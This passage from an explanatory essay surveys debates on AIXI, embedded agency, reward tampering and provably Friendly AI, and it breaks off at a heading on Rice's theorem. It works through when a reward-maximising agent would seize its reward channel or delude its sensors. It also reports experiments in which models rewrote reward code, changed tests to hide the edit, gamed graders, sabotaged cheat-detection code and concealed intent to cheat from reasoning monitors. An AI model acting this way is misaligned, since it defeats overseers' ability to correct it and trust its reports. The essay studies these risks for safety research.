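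In 2014 one of the defenders debated this at length with Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director the following year. The defender argued that AIXI's hypotheses include detailed simulations of a robot with a camera, motors and a processor that gives off heat. As evidence comes in, AIXI gives more weight to the simulations that match the real robot, so it should learn about its body as it learns anything else. Soares accepted that AIXItl might discover that the contents of its memory track its calculations. But he thought it would not pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting that memory, because it takes its own future calculations as given. The defender went back over the simulation, noticed that it receives the robot's next action from outside instead of computing it from the simulated processor, and conceded. Another participant's comment soon made the defender unsure again whether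 the formula requires this.

That doubt seems justified. A world-program can ignore the action it receives. It can describe a world where, after the anvil falls, nothing the agent chooses has any effect and all rewards are zero, or one where a strong magnet makes the robot's arm move at random. For choosing actions, these are close to the ideas of death and brain damage, so the critics overstated their case in claiming that AIXI cannot represent such things. But AIXI has no reason to believe these programs before it is too late. As Bensinger notes, a person who sees a stranger die can infer "that could happen to me", because both are the same kind of thing. AIXI treats the destruction of an identical machine as just another observation. Participants in these debates proved that the theory does not ensure that AIXI would avoid destroying itself, but not that it would do so.

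In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Paul Christiano, later known for his work on training AI from human feedback, had pointed to an almost opposite failure, in which a physical AIXI gets into trouble because it learns what it is made of. He imagined an approximation of AIXI in an indestructible box with one wire in and one wire out. As the agent learns physics, it will consider a program that simulates the whole world, including the computer in the box, and computes the voltage on the output wire from the laws of physics. The program that Hutter's theory calls for has to override physics at that wire and insert the agent's chosen action. The override takes extra bits, so the purely physical program will probably get more weight. That program predicts the same reward whatever the agent chooses, so it has no influence on the choice, which then depends on whatever unlikely hypotheses still give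 the agent's actions an effect. Christiano expected the agent to start behaving erratically.

One could also connect AIXItl's output to its own program memory, so that each action rewrites the agent. Soares objected that after the first such action the machine is probably no longer AIXItl, so the theorems about AIXItl don't apply to its successor. A commenter proposed running AIXItl on a virtual machine that restores a backup after every step. That would allow limited rewriting, but AIXItl's model of the world still wouldn't include the possibility of its own death, and the scheme would fail if anything damaged the backup.

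Some researchers restated the problem from the beginning. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) defined a measure of intelligence for an agent whose environment computes it, can modify it, and limits its time and memory. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares looked for embedded counterparts of Solomonoff's and Hutter's problems. An agent would have to infer from its senses a larger universe that computes it, and then learn to achieve complex goals there. Both papers describe what a solution should do more clearly than how to find one.

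### Reflective oracles

The difficulty of two reasoners modelling each other is older than AIXI. Game theorists say that an agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give some positive probability to what the other players will actually do. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows how easily this condition fails in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect for ever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also on the list, so both players have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever. If the list also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response may be a strategy that is not on the list, and the players then lose the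 grain of truth. As the paper puts it, "a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment", but two agents cannot each be more powerful than the other.

Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at MIRI, and colleagues found a way around this in 2015. They gave the agents access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number p. The oracle has to answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

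The oracle avoids the diagonal argument because it may answer at random. Let D be a program that asks the oracle whether D outputs 1 with a probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because D would always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong because D would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, D outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half. This equals the threshold in the question, where random answers are allowed, so there is no contradiction.

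One can find the right odds for a single program like D by hand, but finding odds for all programs at once is harder, since each answer may depend on many others. Fallenstein's group proved that a consistent set of answers exists, using the kind of fixed-point theorem that John Nash had used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. D's even odds are also the equilibrium strategy in matching pennies, a game where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so any predictable player loses.

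With such an oracle, an AIXI-like agent can consider a class of worlds that includes other agents as powerful as itself. *A Formal Solution* proves that the class contains every computable strategy as well as the ideal Bayesian agents that reason about the class, which restores the grain of truth. That removes the difficulty behind Yudkowsky's challenge that a copy is too big to model. However, these agents still stand outside the worlds they consider, so they have the same anvil problem as AIXI. An agent that can represent its opponent also may not learn to play well, because bad priors can spoil its exploration as they do AIXI's.

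### Embedded agency as a research problem

In 2018 MIRI researchers grouped these difficulties under the name "embedded agency" in a series of illustrated online posts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe *Embedded Agency* as an informal survey of obstacles and use AIXI as the main example of an agent that is not embedded. They write that AIXI consists of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than the world it acts on.

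"Embedded Agency" also surveys problems other than self-knowledge. An agent outside the world can treat the world as a function that takes an action and returns a result, and pick the action with the best result. An embedded agent's action is already part of the world it is trying to predict, so it is unclear what "the result of acting differently" means. The agent also has to be smaller than the world, so its model has to leave things out. Finally, the agent is made of parts, which other things can modify and which may work against each other.

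A Bayesian agent that has to leave things out of its hypotheses can become very confident in a false one, and more data may not correct it. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time, and that the coin is really fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis and each tail halves them. After 100 tosses, there is more than a one in three chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least ten, which leaves the agent at least 1,000 to 1 confident in a falsehood. Later the lead reverses, and the agent becomes just as confident in the other hypothesis. This continues however many tosses it sees. An embedded agent can't expect the exact truth about its world to be among its hypotheses, so it needs a way to reason that works without it.

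### Hypotheses that leave gaps

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, built infra-Bayesianism for agents that can model only part of their world. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, each hypothesis must assign a probability to everything the agent might observe. In Kosoy's theory, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions that agree on the part of the world the agent understands and differ freely on the rest. The agent judges each plan by its expected reward under whichever distribution in the set is worst for that plan, and picks the plan with the highest result.

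AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, describes an agent that understands the bits that arrive on even days but knows nothing about those on odd days. A Bayesian might treat the odd days as coin tosses when perhaps only a third of those bits are ones. Say that on each odd day the agent can either take a sure 0.4 points or bet on a one and get 1 point if it is right. The Bayesian who assumes a fair coin values the bet at 0.5, takes it, and earns about 0.33 on average. The infra-Bayesian, who allows any frequency, values the bet at zero and takes the sure 0.4.

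The infra-Bayesian's caution can lower its score. If two thirds of the bits were ones, it would forgo about 0.27 points on every odd day until it learned a narrower hypothesis. The advantage is that the truth only has to lie somewhere inside one of its sets. An agent can therefore hold a true hypothesis about a world that contains itself, or computers larger than itself, by leaving their behaviour open and being right about the rest.

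This handles worlds that are too big to model, but the agent still has to locate itself in one of them. Kosoy proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism for this purpose. Its hypotheses describe the universe from no particular point of view, together with what the agent believes about the outputs of programs. From these the agent works out which programs the universe is running, and whether its own is among them. The agent's goals then concern which computations take place and what they output, so it can care about things it will never observe, as Dai had wanted. One awkward consequence, which Kosoy acknowledges, is that such an agent can't object to the existence of a computation that suffers, because the mathematics requires that running one more computation never makes things worse.

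### Agents that predict themselves

The most ambitious attempt to repair AIXI itself is *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by a team of mostly Google researchers that includes Hutter. It replaces AIXI's list of environments with a list of universes, each a program that produces the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent starts out uncertain about itself and learns what it tends to do by watching its own actions. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues) had already introduced a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions, but that version still treated the agent as separate from its environment.

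Once actions and observations come from a single program, an action can be evidence about the rest of the world. Universes that contain two similar agents have shorter descriptions than universes that contain two unrelated ones, because the second agent can reuse most of the first one's code. A prior that favours short programs therefore favours universes with similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior the agent's behaviour and its environment always carry some information about each other. This is the inference from other minds to one's own that Bensinger said AIXI could not make. The agent can also treat a universe in which an anvil falls and its actions stop as an ordinary hypothesis.

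The agent follows evidential decision theory, which means it treats its own action as evidence about the world and chooses the action that leads it to expect the highest payoff. Suppose it believes there is a 90% chance that the other player's move will match its own. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points, and defecting is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. The agent cooperates whenever it puts the chance of a match above 5/7. Against an exact copy that chance is 100%, so it passes Yudkowsky's test for roughly the reason he gave in 2003.

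The main theorem is about groups of these agents. If each agent's hypotheses include the true universe, their predictions converge to the truth even while all of them are still learning, and their behaviour approaches what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent then acts nearly optimally given its own beliefs, including those about how its choices relate to other agents' choices. The equilibrium is subjective because it depends on these beliefs, which may be wrong. An agent that never cooperates gets no data on what would happen if it did, so it can go on believing that cooperation would fail. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that similar agents will end up cooperating.

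It also depends entirely on the true universe being among the hypotheses. For this the team relies on the reflective oracle, which lets them construct a class that includes every computable universe as well as universes inhabited by their own agents. No program can implement a reflective oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* shows that a program can at most produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, without any way to tell when they have settled. The prior over universes is uncomputable for the same reason as Solomonoff's.

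Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their agents could be a theoretical model of today's AI agents, which run on language models that predict both the text they receive and the text they write. But a real machine has to work without the oracle, so the universe that contains it may again be too big for its hypotheses to describe.

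## Would an agent that maximises reward seize control of it?

A machine that is part of the world can act on the equipment that delivers its reward. Dai had this in mind in 2002 when he suggested that a clever agent might fool whatever hands out AIXI's rewards. The case that AIXI would interfere with its reward takes four steps:

1. Reward reaches AIXI as a number on an input channel. The formula adds up these numbers and contains no other description of what people want.
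2. In the physical world, some sequences of actions change the numbers directly, for example by rewiring the channel or by forcing the person at the keyboard to type high scores.
3. An agent with an accurate model of its surroundings will find such sequences among its possible plans.
4. It will follow one of them whenever the expected total is higher than for honest work.

Whether the last step holds depends on the rewards, the agent's chance of success and the time it has left. Suppose that honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per cycle. Seizing the channel takes 50 cycles, during which the agent earns nothing. If it succeeds, it earns 1 per cycle from then on, and if it fails, people switch it off. With 1,000 cycles left, honest work earns 600 and a successful takeover earns 950, so the agent should try if its chance of success is above about 63%. With 100 cycles left, honest work earns 60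 and even a certain takeover earns only 50. The same agent can therefore behave well while it is weak or short-sighted and stop later, without any change in its goal.

An agent can also get unearned reward without seizing the channel. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward program counts the dirt in a camera image. The robot could rewrite the program. It could also hold a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera, which fools the camera but leaves the program intact. Or it could push the dirt under the carpet, in which case the camera and program work as designed and the fault lies in the choice of visible dirt as the measure. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward tampering" for rewriting the program and for fooling the camera. It calls the carpet trick "gaming" and leaves it out of the analysis. The distinction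 matters in practice because a better measure of dirt would not stop the robot from using the photograph.

### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the mannequins

The best-known early argument on this question was mostly about gaming. It began in May 2003, when Hibbard (2003) complained in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that the Singularity Institute's guidelines did not define words such as "good" and "mistaken", so rich companies and governments could define them to suit themselves. Yudkowsky replied that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the real danger was that somebody would do it by accident.

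When challenged to name one enforceable regulation that would help, Hibbard proposed that any learning machine above a speed tentatively set at 10^15 operations per second must have human happiness as its only initial source of reinforcement. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the program's output would serve as the learning machine's reward.

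Yudkowsky replied the same day. He wrote that a euphoric drug would satisfy this measure, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The design would appear to work as long as the AI could not replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight.

Hibbard thought Yudkowsky was describing a machine that reacts to stimuli, not an intelligent one. In his view, a baby begins with simple values about touch, warmth and milk, and learning turns these into love for its mother. An intelligent machine would likewise develop a model of what makes people happy in the long run, such as family life, freedom and meaningful work. Hibbard wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was one of his own simple values, and that it had never led him to consider replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

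Three years later, Yudkowsky drafted a book chapter that used Hibbard's proposal, first published in 2001, as an example of technical failure. He replaced the mannequins with molecular smiley faces that fill the galaxy. Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky was "not demonstrating a general problem" and had picked an example that fails for trivial reasons. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, added that the scenario is inconsistent, because an AI able to control the galaxy can't tell a smiley face from a human one. He asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger design, in which the AI would recognise emotions as accurately as any person and keep relearning how to do so. It would average happiness over people, so that it gained nothing by simply making more of them, and count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it gained nothing by killing unhappy people.

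Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as somebody intended. Any program can tell a smiley from a smiling person, since the pixels differ, but the pixels don't determine whether a smiley counts as happiness. Suppose the training data are three human smiles, labelled positive, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled negative. The rules "human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all fifteen pictures, so more computing power doesn't help to choose between them. They give different results only when smileys turn up, and by then the AI may be too powerful to correct. Yudkowsky wanted to use AIXI as a mathematically clear example of a similar problem, but introducing it would have taken too much space.

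Hibbard answered that people agree almost unanimously about what is human, and that a mind rewarded for agreeing with people would learn their consensus. He had proposed such a design in 2004, with one learning process for recognising happiness and another for acting on it. Yudkowsky had already objected that tiny loudspeakers playing "Yes! Good job!" would satisfy the first process.

Hibbard was right that Yudkowsky had shown only that the design could fail. He was also surely right that a machine able to run the world would know what people mean by happiness. But that knowledge doesn't help if the reward depends on something else. AIXI could have a perfect model of human wishes and use it only to predict its next reward. Hibbard's stronger design is at least meant to make the reward depend on the right thing. Yudkowsky dismissed most of its details without examining them.

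### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) formalised the worry about sensors by giving an AIXI-like agent a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can reprogram with each action. A reward-maximising agent can set the box to report the maximum reward of 1 forever. Researchers call this wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their own brains and neglected to eat.

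Let P be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and r its expected average reward if it has a box but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work switches to the delusion box by the time it is 67% sure that the box works, and one that expects 0.9 switches by the time it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be that sure. They call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments" rather than presenting theorems with proofs.

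The problem also arises for agents that don't maximise reward. Ring and Orseau considered an agent that succeeds when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and this agent programs the box to display those observations. An agent that wants to predict its inputs makes the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, which mostly leaves the box alone because using it would reveal nothing about the outside world.

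*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a Singularity Institute paper, set reward maximisers aside partly because an agent that doesn't model itself can't protect or improve its own hardware, so it might never become superintelligent. Ring and Orseau's conclusion about agents whose code the world can change is more worrying. Such an agent can delude itself by overwriting only the reward in its input, so it can still observe everything else. Once its reward is fixed at 1, it has only its own code to lose. In a simplified case, they argue, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

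### Giving the agent a goal in the world

In response to this result, Hibbard (2011), *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes an agent that first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, and then calculates utility from the state of the world in that model. Suppose its utility is 1 when a valve is shut and 0 when it is open, and the valve springs open half the time. With a working sensor, the agent notices if the valve is open and closes it, for a utility of 1. If it used a delusion box to make the sensor always read "shut", it would know that it had caused the reading. It would still give the valve a 50% chance of being shut and expect a utility of only 0.5, so it doesn't use the box.

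Hibbard demonstrated this with two simple examples but did not prove it for agents in general. The designers also have to describe the valve before the agent has learned its model, and hope that the description matches something in that model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, conceded that the agent needs an accurate model, but pointed out that an agent without one has simpler problems, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot himself.

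Daniel Dewey suggested in 2011 that the agent should learn what to value. *Value learners and wireheading* explains the idea with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to its owner's home or workplace. The drone has several candidate utility functions U and scores each action by

Σ(futures) P(future | action) × Σ(U) P(U | future) × U(future)

The middle term needs care because it uses the beliefs about U that the drone would hold in that future. Suppose the owner is equally likely to want a delivery to work or to home, and that deliveries to work always succeed but deliveries home succeed half the time. Asking the owner and obeying is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the drone's rule for updating its beliefs trusts any message from the owner's phone, the drone can do better by sending "work" from that phone itself, which is worth 1. A sound rule would take into account who sent the message.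 The forged message would then leave the drone's beliefs about U unchanged, and going to work without asking would be worth only 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues compared several such designs in a small grid world. The user wants diamonds, but the reward program initially gives reward for rocks. Visiting the user corrects the program's settings, and the agent can also change them by stepping on two special tiles.

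| Agent | What it maximises | What the best version does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | The reward it will actually receive | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, and collects both |
| Current reward, expecting changes | Future states as today's program scores them, allowing for later programs to steer later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Current reward, ignoring changes | The same scores, planned as if today's program would steer every later action | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds |
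| Direct learner | What the user wants, which it has to find out | Visits the user at once, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | The program that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The agent that expects changes to its goal protects a mistaken goal from correction, while the agent that ignores such changes accepts correction only because its plans don't account for them. The direct learner seems closest to what people want. However, it never observes the true reward, so it can't learn from data how the user's behaviour relates to the user's wishes, and somebody has to specify that relationship. Its incentive to gather information could also lead it to interrogate the user by force.

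The proofs behind the table have conditions too. One is that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the program, the agent may have a reason to change it, for instance to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also exclude gaming, so none of these designs would rule out Yudkowsky's mannequins.

AIXI now has a version without rewards. Alex Mennen sketched one in a 2012 post, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function over the agent's whole history and worked out the mathematics. The main difficulty is that some of AIXI's hypotheses eventually stop making predictions, and no program can filter them out.

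One reading is that the agent dies when the predictions stop. Suppose the first cycle's reward has a weight of one half, and each later reward has half the weight of the one before. One action gives a reward of 1 per cycle, and another gives 2 but has a 50% chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. Always choosing the first action is worth 1, while always choosing the second is worth two thirds. Wyeth and Hutter's alternative treats the missing predictions as ignorance and has the agent assume the worst about what follows, much as Kosoy's agents do.

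They prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future hardly affect utility. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, if first pressing a button at time t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t, pressing it one step later is always better. The extension allows an agent to have a goal like Hibbard's, but it doesn't provide one. A utility function that depends only on observations is still vulnerable to the delusion box.

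### The 2022 argument and its assumptions

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a further problem with learning a goal from rewards. In its example, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's goal could be a high number on the box or a high number in front of the camera, and normal experience fits both. The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera, and the reward that follows supports the second.

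Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, says that the conclusion follows from six assumptions. Put simply, they are:

1. The agent thinks of hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the goal that its designers intended.
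4. Testing the two goals against each other costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any game that it can win.

Once the agent controls the signal, it can always use a little more energy to secure that control. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the result as competition for resources that leaves people no energy for things like growing food. Cohen and colleagues also discuss possible ways to avoid this, including agents that plan only a short way ahead and agents that imitate people, and explain their concerns about each.

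The third assumption carries much of the weight. Hibbard's and Dewey's designs both try to build in the kind of bias that it excludes.

### Does training with reward create a reward maximiser?

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, objected to the idea that a trained network has reward as its goal. AIXI compares plans by the reward it expects from them. Standard reinforcement learning methods instead adjust a network's parameters after each attempt, roughly by

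change = step size × reward × gradient of log(probability of the actions taken)

In this formula, reward sets how strongly training reinforces what the network has just done. The network need not represent reward, and after training it usually receives none. If it never tried to seize the reward channel during training, no update made that behaviour more likely.

A reply to Cohen's essay makes a similar point with the example of a monk who knows narcotics would feel better than any meditation but refuses them because they would replace his current goals. Hibbard gave the same reason for not becoming a drug addict.

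The objection shows that a network trained by reward does not necessarily maximise reward. But a network that works out how its grader operates and aims for a high score will do at least as well in training as one that aims to do the task, and better wherever the grader makes mistakes. Researchers need experiments to find out which kind of network results from training.

### Evidence from trained models

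The experiment closest to the AIXI argument came from the AI company Anthropic. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks it could game, at first by flattering users and later by altering a checklist. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, about one in 700, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model without this training never changed the reward code in 100,000 trials. Training a model on tasks it can game can therefore lead it to tamper with its reward, although this model rarely did.

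Gaming itself is much more common. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of software tasks and in 30.4% on another. METR thought this was probably because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the second set. On a task that rewarded fast code, o3 found the grader's own answer in memory, returned it, and disabled the step the grader needed to time it properly. o3 answered no all ten times METR asked whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions. This supports both Hibbard's view that a capable system would know what people mean and Yudkowsky's view that knowing isn't enough.

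*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), another Anthropic experiment, bears on Turner's objection. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave elsewhere. When asked to work on code for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated almost always, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Similar rewards for similar cheating produced models with different tendencies, which is hard to explain if training simply installs reward as the goal.

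Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained an OpenAI model on coding tasks while a second model monitored its written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they also penalised reasoning flagged by the monitor, the model learned to leave its intention to cheat out of its reasoning and often kept cheating. Turner's account explains this easily, since the penalty discouraged writing about cheating while cheating itself was still rewarded.

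These experiments bear mainly on the second and third steps of the AIXI argument. Real graders can be fooled, and trained models find ways to fool them, more often when they can see the grader. The evidence for the fourth step is much weaker. The dangerous plan requires a model to give up reward for a long time in order to control it later, and nobody observed this in these experiments. Good behaviour in such experiments wouldn't rule out the plan either, because an agent that expected a takeover to fail would also behave well.

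Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) described how a takeover could happen without a reward maximiser. Training tries out many policies, and one that seeks influence for its own ends may score well because good scores help it gain influence. Such a system doesn't need to compute anything like AIXI's formula, but it must plan well beyond a single task. The published rates count cheating one task at a time, so they can't show how likely such planning is.

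## What did "provably Friendly AI" mean, and do theorems rule it out?

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, so passing tests would prove little. "Provably Friendly AI" was an attempt to avoid this problem by having the builders mathematically prove something about the machine's goals before it became powerful. Some critics took the phrase to mean a guarantee that the future would go well, and others argued that computability theory makes such guarantees impossible. Yudkowsky meant something narrower, and he had started with a different approach.

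### The engineering plan of 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) approached safety like a cautious engineer who designs a bridge for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He assumed that an AI might become superintelligent within weeks or hours, that its hardware might be faulty, and that its programmers would make basic philosophical mistakes.

Since mistakes were nearly certain, the design had to let the AI recover from them. The AI would be uncertain about its goals and treat the programmers' corrections as evidence of what they should be. This would give it a reason to keep its thinking visible, because hiding a fault would stop the programmers from fixing it. It would also write a readable log of its thoughts to storage that it couldn't alter, so the log would reveal any plan to deceive before the AI could carry it out.

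Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to leave its goals alone for the same reason that Gandhi would have refused to become a murderer: he cared about people, and people would have died. Yudkowsky didn't want to lock the goals in place. In the words of the document's FAQ, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," since an AI that could rewrite itself would get around any lock.

The closest thing to a final test was a "wisdom tournament", in which the AI would work out what it would have done with half its brain shut down, with false information, with bugs in its code and with its safeguards off. If it still made the right decisions, people would have good reason to trust it. Yudkowsky recognized that actually running a deliberately damaged copy would be dangerous, so he proposed one layer of protection for problems twice as bad as expected and a second for problems ten times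 as bad. He said the programmers should stop the tournaments, perhaps permanently, if the first layer failed.

These safeguards don't amount to a proof. The document describes software that its designers can know to be perfectly reliable, but in a fantasy of perfection that also includes a telepathic user interface. The FAQ states that "nothing in this world is perfectly safe" and that the aim is to minimise risk.

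### From bridges to chips

Yudkowsky dated his change of mind to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls realising that the AI he had proposed in 1997 could have killed everyone. He decided that his only safe course would have been to stop until he was certain the next step was safe. The essay doesn't mention proof, but one reader thought proof was the only way to meet this standard. The reader gave the example of an arithmetic overflow that raises the value an AI places on cheesecake from 10^−3 to 10^50.

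Legg objected in the same discussion that people who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so if a team insisted on solving it first, another team would probably build powerful AI before them. Another reader replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner.

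In the book chapter that Hibbard had objected to, Yudkowsky (2006) used computer chip design as an example of how proof might work in practice. Nobody can patch a chip with 155 million transistors once it has left the factory, so engineers prove beforehand that the design is correct. People guide the proof and a machine checks every step, which makes a proof of ten billion steps as reliable as a proof of ten. People alone would miss errors in such a long proof, and the software of the time could not find the proof by itself. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could do both the guiding and the checking when it changed its own code, and so keep its goals through many changes.

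The comparison works well for the reliability of long proofs, but a chip proof establishes only that a circuit matches its specification. Mathematicians settled the specification for division long ago, but nobody had one for "Friendly". Yudkowsky's argument with Hibbard about smiling faces had been about how badly an attempt to write one could go wrong.

### Inside the computer and outside it

*Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (Goertzel, March 2010) described Friendly AI as an attempt to prove what an AI would do to the universe. Yudkowsky corrected this in a comment, saying the proof would cover only events inside the processor. It would establish that the AI pursues a particular goal as well as it can in light of what it believes, and that the AI keeps this whole property, including the requirement to keep it, as it modifies itself.

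Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues explained the distinction with Deep Blue. Inspecting the program could not show that it would beat the world champion, but it might show that the program searched for winning positions and not losing ones. An AI whose plan fails in the outside world can learn from the failure and try another, but an AI that makes a mistake in changing its own goals may no longer have a reason to fix it.

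Goertzel revised the post and introduced the terms "internally" and "physically" Friendly. He thought the first was interesting mainly as a step towards the second, and that getting from one to the other was the harder problem. As an extreme case, he imagined aliens who destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ above 1,000. An AI that intelligent would then doom the Earth even if it had been proved internally Friendly. Any proof about the physical world also depends on the current understanding of physics. Goertzel remarked that someone in the 1800s could have used the physics of the time to "prove" nuclear weapons impossible.

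The same gap exists in ordinary cases, not just far-fetched ones like the aliens. The internal proof would hold equally well for an AI whose goal function counted tiny smiling mannequins, or for one with a good goal and badly mistaken beliefs. The proof also assumes that the computer works as designed. In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted Friendliness to survive radiation that flips bits in memory, while the 2010 argument relied on a chip being an "almost perfectly deterministic" environment.

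Goertzel preferred to aim for an AI that was likely to be beneficial given what people knew about it and the world. He proposed that the AI have two objectives, to pursue its main goal and to keep itself simple enough for people to estimate whether it would achieve that goal. He thought researchers could build small prototypes with existing software, but admitted that these would give only indirect evidence about superhuman systems.

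That October, Goertzel (2010) complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he could find no clear statement of why an AI without a proof would be so dangerous, so he reconstructed the argument. In his version, an advanced AI without a provably Friendly architecture would probably improve itself very rapidly, and would probably end up as one of the vast majority of possible minds, which don't share humanity's complex and fragile values. Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed from the premises but rejected the premises. His disagreement with the Singularity Institute was therefore mostly about how AI would develop, which no theorem could settle.

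### Why prove anything if the proof may be wrong?

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, which Kaj Sotala co-wrote, raised the practical objection that the Singularity Institute's future proof might contain a mistake, and that the working system would be full of compromises the proof didn't cover. Even a theoretically Friendly AI would therefore need the same imperfect protections as any other AI. The paper compared a 10% chance of complete safety with a 40% chance of 40% safety. The expected safety is 10% for the first and 16% for the second, so the less ambitious plan looks better.

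Yudkowsky replied that "some imaginary 100% perfect safety concept" was never the point. He was worried about risks that add up. Suppose that each change an AI makes to itself has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals. After a million changes, the probability that the goals are still intact is

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

If each change independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of making a billion changes without a failure is about 10^−434. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a risk per change below about one in a hundred billion, which no realistic amount of testing could establish.

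Proof helps because its risks don't add up in this way when every change has to pass the same checker, since all the changes share that checker's faults. If there is a 5% chance that the axioms or the checker are unsound in a way that matters, the total risk is about 5% whether the AI makes ten changes or a billion. That is still a significant risk, but if the risks did add up, failure would be nearly certain after enough changes.

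The calculation assumes that a corrupted goal stays corrupted. An AI that could detect and undo bad changes, as the 2001 design was supposed to, would face a much lower risk from each one. But the AI may also rewrite the code that detects bad changes.

Yudkowsky also rejected the critique's 40% figure. He thought that people who settle for a plan with a 40% chance of working don't examine it closely enough to see that its real chance is about zero. He advised picking a smaller problem and solving it in a way that lets one know it is solved. This is good advice for learning a subject, but it doesn't show that the informal plans all fail, and the estimate of about zero was his own judgement. He still saw a use for tripwires that shut the AI down when it starts looking for ways to deceive its programmers. As with the wisdom tournaments, he thought an alarm should lead people to abandon the whole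 approach, not to patch the AI and continue.

### Rice's theorem

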